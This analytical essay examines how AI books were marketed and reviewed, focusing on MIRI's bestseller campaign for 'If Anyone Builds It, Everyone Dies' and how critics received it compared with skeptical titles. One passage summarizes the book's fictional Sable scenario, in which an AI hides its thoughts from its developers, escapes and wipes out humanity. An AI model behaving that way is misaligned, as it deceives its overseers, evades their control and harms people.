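Pre-orders can also raise the total indirectly, by encouraging a larger print run. *Eliezer and I wrote a book* told supporters that orders were especially valuable for this reason if placed before the first printing in mid-June or the second in mid-July. Soares had heard that 10,000 pre-orders would give the book a good chance of making the list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be a big deal. The 10,000 figure looks cautious in hindsight, since the book made the list with fewer than about 9,200 print sales at BookScan shops in its first week, including pre-orders.

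### Bulk orders and the dagger

The *Times* wants its lists to reflect what individual consumers buy, so a company that orders several hundred copies for its staff presents a problem. Electric Literature's *Are Conservative Titles Using Shady Tricks to Get Onto the Bestseller List?* quotes the newspaper's rule that the editors of the best-seller desk decide whether to include bulk purchases, using vetting and audit methods that they keep private. They print a dagger beside any title whose bulk purchases they include. In a reply that the Bangor Daily News (2024) printed, the *Times* gave corporate purchases and special promotions as examples of bulk sales and said it factors in their influence "accordingly", without giving much detail.

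A dagger therefore means that the *Times* knew of bulk sales and counted at least some of them. It doesn't mean the *Times* found cheating. Donald Trump Jr.'s *Triggered* carried one in 2019 (Michigan Public, 2019). A book without a dagger may still have had bulk orders that the editors excluded or failed to notice.

Some bulk buyers try to avoid notice. Jane Friedman's *Gaming the New York Times Bestseller List* describes the case of *Handbook for Mortals*, a novel by an unknown author from a new publisher. Someone phoned shops, asked whether they reported sales to the *Times*, and placed bulk orders with those that did. The novel entered the young adult list in first place.

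Only two of the seven AI books have a documented place on the *New York Times* list, so only they could have carried a dagger. The Bestseller Observatory's copy of the October 5 list shows no dagger beside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it shows none beside the neighboring titles either, and the site may omit the symbol. The 15th place of *Empire of AI* comes from library reprints of the list, which give only a title, the authors and a sentence of description. No evidence of a dagger has turned up for either book, but these copies can't rule one out.

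### The campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025) opened the campaign in mid-May, on the day pre-orders began. In a longer appeal on LessWrong, the forum on rationality and AI risk that Yudkowsky founded, Soares asked readers to pre-order, to talk to friends and family over the summer, and to approach any famous people they knew for endorsements. He wanted the endorsements by May 30 if possible, in time to print them on the book. Readers also offered unsolicited advice. Several disliked the cover, one had at first thought the book was self-published, and a former graphic designer posted alternative designs.

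The endorsements were stronger than MIRI had expected. By June they included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church, the security expert Bruce Schneier and several former national security officials. One supporter said Bernanke's endorsement came about after they gave an advance copy to a childhood friend, an economist's son, who liked the book enough to recommend it to Bernanke.

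Some forum members objected that the praise was filtered evidence, since MIRI could publish it and leave out other reactions. A MIRI employee answered that the institute had sent out few copies, mostly to people whose views on AI it didn't know well, and had received few negative reactions, although some people never replied.

Several endorsers recommended reading the book without accepting its conclusion. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) includes praise from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who called it worth reading to understand why many people consider superintelligent AI uniquely risky. Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, recommended it to anyone who wants to follow the debate about regulation. Such endorsements are weak evidence for the book's thesis, but they were probably very useful as marketing. A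 shopper who sees the title may first wonder whether the authors are cranks, and praise from a former central banker quickly addresses that doubt.

In July MIRI offered two online events to people who pre-ordered the book: an August 10 conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*, and a September Q&A with both authors. At the book team's request, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander told readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about pre-orders.

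Some weeks before publication, a supporter, citing a question-and-answer session, put pre-orders at around 5,000. This secondhand figure is the only one to have surfaced, and it isn't broken down by format or country.

MIRI also paid for advertising. *IABIED Advertisement Design Competition* (2025) offered up to four prizes of $1,000 for designs for a San Francisco billboard, subway posters in Washington or New York, and anything else useful, such as a T-shirt or a trailer. About half the outdoor advertising was due to run before publication and the rest after. One judge discouraged a slogan about superintelligence being close, because the book takes no strong position on timing.

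In August a MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, gave more precise buying instructions in *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. American pre-orders counted most toward bestseller lists. Orders of around ten copies were fine, but list compilers could penalize orders of more than about 50. Anyone who wanted 50 for an office or a school could get a discount. The employee asked people to buy only copies that someone would read.

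On publication day, MIRI reminded supporters that pre-orders and first-week sales count together, and suggested buying a few extra copies as Christmas gifts. It asked for reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, published discussion questions, and offered to support reading groups, possibly with copies of the book. By then, MIRI had hired a publicist, the *New York Times* had profiled Yudkowsky, and *The Atlantic* had run an edited excerpt.

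Some events came too late to affect the first week's rank. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, held its first listed book event in London on September 22 and scheduled others for October in Berlin, San Francisco, Canberra and Phoenix. Soares was due to speak at a Washington bookshop on September 26.

In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI wrote that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive and that members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It added that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. MIRI was describing its own work to donors and didn't name the members, so the claim about Congress is hard to check.

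The appeal didn't list the campaign's cost separately. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in total in 2025, compared with between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. The campaign therefore didn't make total spending unusually high, perhaps because staff moved over from other work. MIRI's communications team had roughly seven full-time employees, including the two authors.

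A forum member asked how much each project cost. A MIRI employee replied that the organization doesn't publish exhaustive breakdowns, partly because it wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one. The employee also called the book "a slam dunk". The fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million, well short of its $6 million target even with a $1.6 million matching grant.

### The precedent of *What We Owe the Future*

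The philosopher William MacAskill is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. His *What We Owe the Future* (2022), about our obligations to people who will live long after us, reached 7th on the *Times* hardcover nonfiction list, with a dagger beside it to show that some retailers had reported bulk orders. Members of the movement's forum asked how many of the sales came from effective altruist organizations buying copies to give away.

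Someone involved in the launch said that MacAskill was doing a couple of events that included bulk purchases for attendees. Several university groups had also placed large orders early in the summer for autumn reading groups. The team had encouraged early sales because the publisher planned a print run typical of a philosophy book, and a reprint can take more than a month. Copies of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an earlier book on AI risk, had run low at its launch, and customers had to wait.

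According to the explanation, these purchases made up a minority of sales. One reader pointed out that "a minority" could mean just under half or 1%. Another asked whether organizations that MacAskill worked for or helped to govern had urged the student groups to order, and doubted that bulk orders from affiliated groups were the best way to prevent a shortage. The explanation is plausible, but it gives no percentage, so nobody can tell whether the book would have made the list without the large orders.

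The campaign for MacAskill's book is the closest precedent for MIRI's, since the two drew on overlapping communities. University groups placed large orders for MacAskill's, whereas MIRI's staff told supporters to keep orders small and to contact the institute if they had a real use for many copies. Copies bought for a reading group reach readers, but they aren't evidence that each reader would have chosen the book in a shop.

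### The audiences of the skeptical authors

Bender and Hanna have hosted a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, since August 31, 2022, more than two and a half years before *The AI Con* came out. Walters (2025) traces the book's humor to the show in *The ouroboros of hype*, a review for the design magazine *Eye*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a newsletter, also called *AI Snake Oil*, while working on their book. Both pairs could therefore announce a publication date, at no cost, to people who already liked their arguments.

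An audience like this helps a book's rank only if its members buy at the same time. A podcast with 50,000 regular listeners would need one in ten of them to order before publication to match the 5,000 pre-orders reported for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Listeners who buy in August add as much to the publisher's sales for the year as those who buy in May, but they don't improve the book's rank in May.

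Both sides have a cause, and the difference is that MIRI had a staff, a mailing list and a budget for turning support into orders before a deadline. Walters describes the last chapter of *The AI Con* as a call to action, with a checklist for "everyday resistance", and a reader could easily see buying the book as part of that resistance.

MIRI's campaign is also unusually well documented, because MIRI relied on volunteers and had to explain in public what it wanted from them. Harper and Princeton University Press had marketing departments and no reason to publish their plans for pre-orders, tours and launch events. The thinner record for the skeptical books therefore doesn't mean that their authors did little to promote them.

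### Was the bestseller status manufactured?

Supporters were open about having worked for the ranking. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* celebrates a result that the authors and much of the forum had "tried really hard to get to happen". A critic could fairly reply that the ranking measured how well the community was organized and was weak evidence that the general public wanted the book.

The most damaging version of the charge would be that supporters bought copies nobody wanted. MIRI repeatedly asked them not to, but it also told them they could safely order five or ten copies each. At ten copies each, 500 people could have produced 5,000 pre-orders. No evidence confirms or rules out such concentrated buying. There were probably fewer buyers than copies, but how many fewer is unknown.

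Targeted buying at shops that report to the *Times*, as happened with *Handbook for Mortals*, should push a book higher on that list than its sales elsewhere justify. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* held the same position relative to its neighbors on the *Times* list and the Publishers Weekly chart, which is evidence against targeted buying. But this comparison wouldn't detect supporters who each ordered several copies from a large online retailer, because those sales would raise both counts.

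Pre-order drives are also normal. Planet Money's *How to make a BOOK into a bestseller* (2026) describes a "playbook" that publishers and authors use to build up early sales and get onto the *Times* list. It distinguishes this playbook from a long history of shadier methods. Soares said the publisher had advised that pre-orders would help. At least eight of the 15 books on the October 5 list were in their first week, so rivals also benefited from pre-orders, and several authors, such as Matthew McConaughey and Charlie Sheen, had much bigger ready-made audiences. Randi Weingarten, who leads one of the largest teachers' unions in America, was 10th, two places below Yudkowsky and Soares.

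MIRI's spending was less normal, because the institute was willing to spend more on promoting the book than the book would earn. A commercial publisher has little reason to do that, and a skeptical book with an ordinary marketing budget had no such subsidy. The rank of 8th reflects MIRI's effort as well as the appeal of the argument, so it does not show that the public preferred doom to skepticism. The available evidence does not justify calling the rank "manufactured", however.

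The book dropped off the list in its second week. The campaign may have pulled sales forward and left fewer for later, or keen readers may have bought the book at once because they wanted it. Most new books on the autumn charts fell in the same way, so the drop does not show which explanation is right.

Sales fell after the first week, but new demand may not have. If 5,000 of the first week's sales were pre-orders, and the total was the 6,000 or 7,000 that the neighboring books suggest, then only 1,000 or 2,000 copies went to people who decided to buy that week. Second-week sales were below 3,694, so they could have been higher than those 1,000 or 2,000 copies, or as low as a few hundred. The calculation is rough, because some of the 5,000 may have been e-books, audiobooks or British orders, and other pre-orders came in after the count. Sales figures for November or December would be a much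 better guide to whether the book found readers beyond its supporters.

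## Reviewers who judged both kinds of book

MIRI could choose which endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to print, but it could not control what reviewers wrote. Reviews of the two kinds of book are easier to compare when the same journal covered both, and easiest when the same person did.

*Kirkus Reviews* and *Publishers Weekly* reviewed both *The AI Con* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Library Journal* reviewed the first, and *Booklist* reviewed the second. Stephen Marche, a novelist and essayist, covered both books in a single article for the *New York Times* on August 27, 2025.

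### The trade reviews side by side

The trade journals also reviewed a second doom book, which slightly reduces the dominance of one title in that group. James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* came out on September 16, 2025, the same day as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Barrat, a filmmaker, contends that generative AI could lead to a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than people, which would probably try to destroy them. The Kirkus review explains that the title refers to AIs rapidly improving themselves until they outpace people and escape human control.

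Publishers Weekly reviewed a later skeptical book, Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, which is about AI hype. In automation theory, a centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as a cyclist. Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who has to help the machine, such as a worker on an assembly line.

| Book | *Kirkus Reviews* | *Publishers Weekly* | *Library Journal* | *Booklist* |
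|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (doom) | "timely and terrifying"; no star | "urgent clarion call" | None found | "fire alarm"; starred |
| *The Intelligence Explosion* (doom) | "urgent threat"; no star | "bleak survey" | None found | None found |
| *The AI Con* (skeptical) | "refreshingly contrarian"; no star | "scathing takedown" | "thorough, witty, and accessible"; starred | None found |
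| *AI Snake Oil* (skeptical) | "highly useful advice"; starred | "capable examination" | None found | None found |
| *More Everything Forever* (skeptical) | "important and sober investigation"; starred | "searing takedown" | None found | None found |
| *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (skeptical) | None found | "lively report" | None found | None found |
| *Empire of AI* (borderline) | "well-reported"; no star | None found | None found | None found |

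No trade review of *Taming Silicon Valley* or *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* has turned up. Gaps in the table are weak evidence that a journal ignored a book, because booksellers' lists of reviews are incomplete. One bookseller's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites Kirkus and Publishers Weekly but leaves out Booklist, the journal that gave the book a starred review.

The main rivals each received one known star, both from journals that librarians read. Bender and Hanna's *Reviews* page for *The AI Con* lists its star from Library Journal. Kirkus's decisions are visible for six of the books, more than any other journal's. It starred *AI Snake Oil* and, according to Page-A-Day's page for the book, Becker's *More Everything Forever*. Both are skeptical books, but so are three of the six, and two stars given at random would both go to skeptical books one time in five, so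 the stars don't show that Kirkus prefers skeptics.

Trade reviews gave bookshops more notice of some books than of others. Kirkus posted its review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on May 30, 2025, more than fifteen weeks before publication and about two weeks before the planned first printing. The Publishers Weekly review is dated July 21, eight weeks before publication. That was about twice as much notice as the magazine gave for *The AI Con*, but less than it gave for *AI Snake Oil*.

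### Balance and evidence

The four complete Publishers Weekly reviews range from about 205 words for *AI Snake Oil* to about 220 for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which leaves each reviewer room for one or two complaints.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's doom book complained that it offers "precious few opposing viewpoints", although not all experts share its outlook, and that some of its parables and analogies work less well than others. None of the three skeptical books was criticized for leaving out opposing views. The reviewer of *The AI Con* thought its stories about AI's ills sometimes risk piling up without enough analysis. The reviewer of *AI Snake Oil* found parts of the book familiar, especially the passages on racial bias in facial recognition and on data labelers' working conditions. The Publishers Weekly review of *More Everything Forever* contains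 no complaint.

That looks like a double standard. *The AI Con* makes the sweeping claim that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality", and many experts disagree with that too. Outside the trade press, LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) did hold the book to this standard. It credits the book with identifying real problems, such as the energy that data centers use, but finds that it falls short of the objective analysis the subject needs.

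Publishers Weekly has a partial defense. A skeptical book has to describe the claims it attacks, so its opponents appear throughout, even if they would object to the description. The magazine's short account of Becker's book mentions Elon Musk's plan to colonize Mars, Sam Bankman-Fried's longtermism, and Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers will recreate human consciousness by 2045. Its account of Yudkowsky and Soares names no opponent. The doom claim is also much larger, and a reviewer can reasonably want more testing of the claim that everyone on Earth will die than of the claim that robotaxis usually need remote drivers.

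The defense doesn't explain why the reviewers endorsed the books differently. In the Publishers Weekly review of *More Everything Forever*, Becker's critiques "expose" the self-serving stories of tech billionaires. In the review of their book, Bender and Hanna "drive home" the troubling ways in which AI is changing society. A story can be exposed as self-serving only if it is self-serving, so a reviewer who uses these verbs accepts the books' conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is described as a "frightening warning that deserves to be reckoned with", but a reader can agree with that description and still think the warning is false.

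The heading of the doom review also gives the subtitle as *Why Superhuman AI Will Kill Us All*, but the published book uses *Would*. The authors' claim depends on someone building the system, so *Will* makes them sound more fatalistic than they are. The wording may have come from early publicity. The review itself explains that the authors think people can prevent the outcome.

Kirkus treated the two books more evenly. Its reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* found the arguments that risks are elevated and time is short "persuasive". The reviewer thought some scenarios "extreme or unrealistic", but the examples were the hopes that world leaders might agree on what the problem is and work together to solve it. The reviewer was therefore more skeptical of that cooperation than of the danger. This is still a weaker position than the book's thesis, since someone who puts the chance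 of catastrophe at 5% could agree that the risk is elevated but would disagree strongly with Yudkowsky and Soares.

The Kirkus reviewer of *The AI Con* begins by telling readers that bots probably won't kill them or save them. The reviewer mostly retells the book's argument with approval and names no fault, but includes some of its concessions, such as the usefulness of machine learning for checking spelling and processing medical images. Kirkus recommended both this book, which treats the robot apocalypse as a distraction, and another that treats it as urgent. Each reviewer seems to have accepted the premises of the book under review.

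Library Journal went furthest in adopting a book's point of view. Its reviewer begins by stating that AI is just a marketing term, without attributing the claim to Bender and Hanna, then says they "excellently elucidate" why generative AI has never lived up to its reputation. The reviewer expresses no reservations about the book's evidence or balance. Booklist's reviewer of the doom book was warm but more careful. In an extract on the review aggregator Book Marks, the reviewer says the book demands serious attention "whether one agrees with its conclusions or not".

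The main rivals, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *The AI Con*, have three trade reviews each. All three reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* signaled in some way that a sensible reader might not accept everything in it, while no reviewer of *The AI Con* did. Kirkus came closest with the word "contrarian", acknowledging that the authors hold a minority view but counting it in their favor.

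One possible reason is that book reviewers have something at stake. Every trade review of *The AI Con* highlights the harm AI does to creative work. Publishers Weekly describes the 2023 screenwriters' strike, in which writers objected to lower pay for "rewriting" AI scripts even when the changes amounted to a new script. Kirkus mentions the collapse of creative industries and the theft of intellectual property, and Library Journal the damage to cultural industries. Professional book reviewers could easily feel that this argument was about them. But the book covers the subject at length, so a reviewer with no such stake might have chosen the same examples.

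Six short reviews are a small sample. Publishers Weekly and Kirkus don't name the reviewers, so the one who wanted opposing viewpoints from Yudkowsky and Soares may never have read *The AI Con*. If different people wrote the two reviews, the inconsistency came from the magazine's editing rather than from one person applying two standards.

The journals also disagree about what is in the books. According to Publishers Weekly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can stop generative AI from producing false information and that this undercuts the hoped-for gains in efficiency. One of their examples is the news site CNET, which found errors in many of its AI-written articles. According to Kirkus, they think the "great advantages" of generative AI outweigh its problems, and they reserve their horror stories for predictive systems that deny people benefits or cause them to lose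 their jobs.

Kirkus treated *AI Snake Oil* as a consumer guide and ended its review by recommending the advice to nearly everyone. It therefore starred the book for being useful and clearly written, which doesn't show that it favored skepticism. Publishers Weekly described it as another book in a crowded genre of complaint.

Trade journals are mild in their judgments, as the verdicts on Kirkus's online reviews show. Kirkus gives *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the verdict "GET IT", and gives the same verdict to the two other books promoted on that page, a political argument about housing and energy and a neurosurgeon's memoir of dying. None of the complete trade reviews recommends against a book. Most of the information in these reviews is therefore in small differences in tone, which are easy to overread.

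### Where the reviewers' phrases came from

Some phrases that seem to reveal a reviewer's frame also appear in the book's publicity. Publishers Weekly called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* an "urgent clarion call". The promotional description on the bookseller's page includes the phrases "clarion call for humanity" and "this urgent book". Booklist's phrase "fire alarm" also appears on a publisher's page, where the actor Mark Ruffalo endorses the book as "a fire alarm ringing with clarity and urgency".

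There is a similar case among the skeptical books. Publishers Weekly called *The AI Con* a "scathing takedown", which resembles an endorsement on Bender and Hanna's page, where the scholar Ruha Benjamin calls the book a "hard-hitting, no-nonsense takedown". Publishers Weekly also used the word "takedown" for Becker's book.

Advance copies usually come with a description and often with endorsements, so reviewers may have picked up the publisher's wording. Publishers also revise their descriptions after good reviews, so they may have borrowed from the reviewers, or everyone may have used the same stock phrases. "Clarion call" and "takedown" describe types of book, so they are much stronger evidence that a reviewer recognized what each book was meant to be than that the reviewer thought it succeeded.

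Publishers' and authors' pages also cut the reviews they quote. Bender and Hanna's page quotes Publishers Weekly's "scathing takedown" and its line about fodder for AI skeptics, but an ellipsis replaces the complaint about undigested anecdotes that came between them. This is ordinary publishing practice, but relying on such extracts would make every book seem highly praised. Book Marks kept the complaints when it excerpted Publishers Weekly's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so comparing the two extracts would make the doom book look worse reviewed than it was.

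### Stephen Marche in the *New York Times*

Marche's article, "A.I. Bots or Us: Who Will End Humanity First?", covered three books. *A.I. Primers* (Simanaitis, 2025), a blog post prompted by the article, lists the third as Richard Susskind's *How to Think About AI*. Publishers Weekly, in its review of the same title, describes the book as an overview of AI's benefits and threats. The two main rivals therefore shared the article with a book that belongs to neither group.

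Marche was scornful of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the passage that Book Marks reprints, Marche says it "reads like a Scientology manual", full of weird and unhelpful parables, with extra notes accessed through QR codes. Marche compares following its tangents to being locked in a room with the most annoying students from college while they try mushrooms for the first time.

Publishers Weekly had also complained about the parables, but it treated them as an uneven teaching device in a book that still deserved consideration, whereas Marche used them as evidence of what sort of people the authors are. No trade reviewer compared the authors to members of a sect or showed much interest in their personalities. Kirkus and Publishers Weekly identified them by their jobs at MIRI and then discussed the argument.

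The comparison with Scientology doesn't address the book's argument, which could be right about neural networks even if the book reads like a cult's handbook. But a reader deciding what to buy learns from it that the book is strange, that its authors belong to a closed world, and that a critic in the country's most prestigious book pages found them tiresome. Some readers would decide not to buy the book, and a few would probably order it out of curiosity.

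Marche's *New York Times* review of *The AI Con* seems to have contained little praise that Bender and Hanna could quote. Their page quotes 13 publications, including *Nature*, *Science*, the *New York Review of Books* and a design magazine, but not the *New York Times*, and authors seldom leave out a usable phrase from that newspaper. Either a lukewarm review or one that praised the book for something they didn't want to advertise could explain the omission. Marche's scorn for the doom book is therefore poor evidence of enthusiasm for *The AI Con*.

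The newspaper wasn't hostile to skeptical books in general. It called Becker's *More Everything Forever* "smart and wonderfully readable", according to Hachette UK's page for the book.

The timing of Marche's *Times* article favored the doom book. The article appeared 20 days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale, while MIRI was still collecting pre-orders, and 15 weeks after *The AI Con* came out, much too late to help that book in its first weeks. Newspapers usually review a book close to its publication, so the doom book probably prompted the article, and the editors probably included Bender and Hanna's book for balance. The editors may instead have been waiting for enough AI books to fill a joint review.

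Reviewing *The AI Con* alongside a doom book also changed what it seemed to be about. The headline was about who will end humanity, which made the skeptical book look like an argument that nobody will. Bender and Hanna do reject the extinction story, but most of what the trade reviewers found in their book concerns pay, surveillance, data theft and facial recognition that misidentifies people of color as crime suspects. They also deny that doomers and boosters are opposites, since both groups exaggerate what the machines can do. According to the summary from *Science* on their page, apocalyptic fears help to sustain the con. Presenting doom and skepticism as the two sides of the debate in a joint review therefore contradicts part of their argument.

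Susskind's book offers a better way to describe the disagreement. It distinguishes "process-thinkers", such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, who care about how AI works, from "outcome-thinkers", such as the diplomat Henry Kissinger, who care about what it can accomplish. Bender and Hanna are mostly process-thinkers. In their view, a language model produces text without understanding it, so it can't intend to wage war on anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares care more about outcomes. They would worry about a machine that reliably beats people at achieving its goals, whether or not it understood anything. The distinction doesn't fit them perfectly, because they also rely on a claim about process, that developers grow these systems and can't interpret the result.

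### Other joint reviews

Other critics paired *The AI Con* with different books. Judith Bishop's essay for *Australian Book Review*, *AI will kill us/save us*, discusses it with *Empire of AI*. The essay's title includes both predictions, but its subtitle, "Hype and harm in the new economic order", shifts the subject to money and power. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* pairs *The AI Con* with James Boyle's *The Line*, which is about whether a machine could ever count as a person.

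Neither essay compares a skeptical book with a doom book, so neither can replace Marche's as a test of how one critic judged the two groups. They do show that what a book seems to be about depends partly on the book it is reviewed with. Bender and Hanna's book is part of a shared attack on an industry when paired with *Empire of AI*, and part of an argument about minds when paired with *The Line*. It looks mainly like a book about whether everyone will die only when paired with Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

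Critics also reviewed the doom book alongside similar books. Kevin Canfield recommended it in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, under a headline about two new books that foretell doom. A critic who reviews two warnings together can compare how convincing they are, but has less reason to ask whether the whole genre is mistaken.

### Same publication, different critics

Several newspapers and magazines reviewed books from both groups in separate articles. *The Guardian* reviewed both main rivals favorably. Its reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought everyone with an interest in the future had a duty to read it. In the extract on Bender and Hanna's page, the reviewer of their book says they argue "persuasively" that relying on AI is bad for everyone.

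*New Scientist* reviewed the skeptical book more favorably than the doom book. Jacob Aron called the doom book's argument "fatally flawed", while the magazine found many of *The AI Con*'s arguments about harm to society "compelling – and correct". It said those arguments hold "regardless of whether you think these systems might be more powerful than they suggest", so it endorsed Bender and Hanna's arguments about harm without endorsing their low estimate of the technology.

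*The Atlantic* called Becker's *More Everything Forever* a "much-needed reality check", according to Page-A-Day's page. When the doom book came out in September, Becker reviewed it for the magazine and called Yudkowsky and Soares earnest but "just wrong". The two verdicts agree, but they are hardly independent, since the author praised in the first wrote the second. The magazine had also published an excerpt from the doom book, so it wasn't trying to keep the argument from its readers.

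*The Spectator* and *The Spectator Australia* published very different judgments of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2025 Paul Wood called it an important book in a *Spectator* article on why the world must pull the plug on superintelligence. Less than four weeks later, *The Spectator Australia* published *The end is nigh* (2025), with a summary line describing the book as "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". If two critics under one name can differ that much over a single book, some of the gap between a journal's reviews of two different books must come from the choice of reviewer, which readers can't see when trade reviews are unsigned.

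## Newspapers and magazines on the doom books

Newspaper and magazine critics were much harder on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than the trade journals were. Of 15 British and American reviews, four were favorable, four were divided and seven were hostile. Including Stephen Marche's joint review in the *New York Times* would bring the hostile total to eight. But the hostile critics disagree about what is wrong with the book, and one of them, Clara Collier, is worried about superintelligent AI herself.

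The count leaves out newsletters and publications from other countries, and it probably misses some shorter notices.

### The verdicts

David Shariatmadari, the *Guardian*'s nonfiction books editor, found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times* of London, thought its claims credible, could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicts, and hoped the book was wrong. Kevin Canfield wrote in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it makes powerful arguments.

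Paul Wood also recommended it in The Spectator, but the article, *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, is closer to a reported feature than a review. Wood interviewed Soares and consulted two critics. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks called the extinction story "crap", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance of AI killing everyone at 2% or higher. Wood concludes that even the slimmest chance of losing all life on Earth justifies caution, and someone who accepts Aaronson's 2% could easily agree. In a *New York Times* profile that DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky giving a far higher figure, a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter.

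Some reviews were mixed. Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that the scenarios seemed too bizarre to be true, but that he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Ian Leslie wrote in *The Observer* that the book was a lot of fun for one about human extinction, but he wasn't convinced that superintelligence is close or that it would probably wipe out humanity. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the national-security site *Lawfare*, treats the case as open.

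In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a post introducing his review for the *Times Literary Supplement*, Marcus notes that the physicist Max Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, while the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. Marcus places the truth somewhere in between.

Grace Byron's review for the *Washington Post* is probably the mildest of the hostile reviews. In an excerpt in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, titled *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Byron calls the authors experts in their field and finds the predictions terrifying but not equally convincing. Byron complains that the book's instructions are vague and its arguments belabored.

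Collier's review *More Was Possible*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's book without denying the danger it warns about. Collier, who like them identifies as a rationalist, tells newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, because the argument there is at least consistent.

In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a *New Statesman* essay, Watkins (2025) dismisses both the book and Yudkowsky as unserious. *Reason*'s reviewer, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, wants extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim but finds thought experiments and unexamined premises. The other hostile reviewers are Adam Becker in *The Atlantic*, Jacob Aron in *New Scientist*, and James Ball.

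Ball's hostile review, *The end is nigh – or is it?*, ran in the British *Spectator* of October 18, 2025. Wood's favorable article had appeared in the magazine's World edition, which is aimed mainly at Americans.

| Reviewer and publication | Verdict | Frame | Mostly about | Known stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shariatmadari, *The Guardian* | Favorable | Warning | Argument | None |
| Whipple, *The Times* | Favorable | Warning and thriller | Argument | None |
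| Canfield, *San Francisco Chronicle* | Favorable | Warning | Argument | None |
| Wood, The Spectator (World edition) | Favorable | Warning from a prophet | Both | None |
| Levy, *Wired* | Divided | Warning too strange to believe | Argument | None |
| Leslie, *The Observer* | Divided | Thriller | Argument | None |
| Marcus, *Times Literary Supplement* | Divided | Overstated warning | Argument | Wrote a skeptical book |
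| Kraus, *Lawfare* | Divided | Unproven case | Argument | None |
| Becker, *The Atlantic* | Hostile | Creed | Both | Wrote a skeptical book |
| Aron, *New Scientist* | Hostile | Distraction | Argument | None |
| Byron, *Washington Post* | Hostile | Creed | Both | None |
| Watkins, *New Statesman* | Hostile | Prophet and sect | Authors | None |
| Ball, *The Spectator* | Hostile | Bad science fiction | Both | None |
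| Collier, *Asterisk* | Hostile | Outdated argument | Argument | Belongs to the authors' movement |
| Unnamed here, Reason | Hostile | Pretext for a ban | Argument | Libertarian magazine |

The frames are judgments, and another reader might label a few of them differently. The fourth column better shows how the critics approached the books. Only Watkins wrote mostly about the authors, and the four favorable and four divided critics all gave the argument serious attention.

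### Warning, thriller, prophet and distraction

Reviewers who treat the book as a warning can recommend it without sharing its certainty. In *Book of the Day*, a review for the *New Zealand Listener*, McLauchlan (2025) sets out the book's case, gives several reasons to doubt it, and ends by asking how many chances readers want to take with humanity's future. The reviewer for the magazine *India's World* found the book more unusual and unsettling than most technology books, which predict either utopia or a manageable disaster.

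A review on BJGP Life, the website of a British medical journal, mentions that Yudkowsky and Soares end more calmly, quoting C.S. Lewis's advice to people living under the threat of the atomic bomb to carry on doing sensible and human things.

The journalist Kelsey Piper takes the warning most literally. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Piper writes that when a book claims everyone will die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct, however tempted a reviewer is to reflect on the author or the cultural moment. Watkins, by contrast, professes not to know whether AI will kill everyone, and argues that Yudkowsky was really writing about his own fear of death.

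The comparison to a thriller comes largely from three chapters in the middle of the book about Sable, an AI that hides its thoughts from its developers, escapes, recruits human helpers and eventually wipes out humanity. Whipple thought the book read at times like a thriller whose thrills come from the loss of everything of value. Watkins, who disliked almost everything else, considered these the best chapters, while Ball dismissed them and Marcus didn't care for the story either.

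Calling the book a thriller probably helps to sell it, but may also make the danger seem fictional. According to McLauchlan, Yudkowsky answers that an accurate description of a world with superintelligence should sound like science fiction, because a description of today's world would have sounded that way to people 200 years ago.

Both friendly and hostile writers presented Yudkowsky as a prophet. Wood calls him the leading prophet of AI doom and describes his fedora and glittering gold top hat. The *New York Times* profile, which supporters considered fair, compares him to a doomsday preacher. Byron begins by comparing the world of AI to an arcane religion with priests and worshipers. Wood, Ball, Watkins and McLauchlan all mention his Harry Potter fan fiction, which Watkins puts at 661,619 words.

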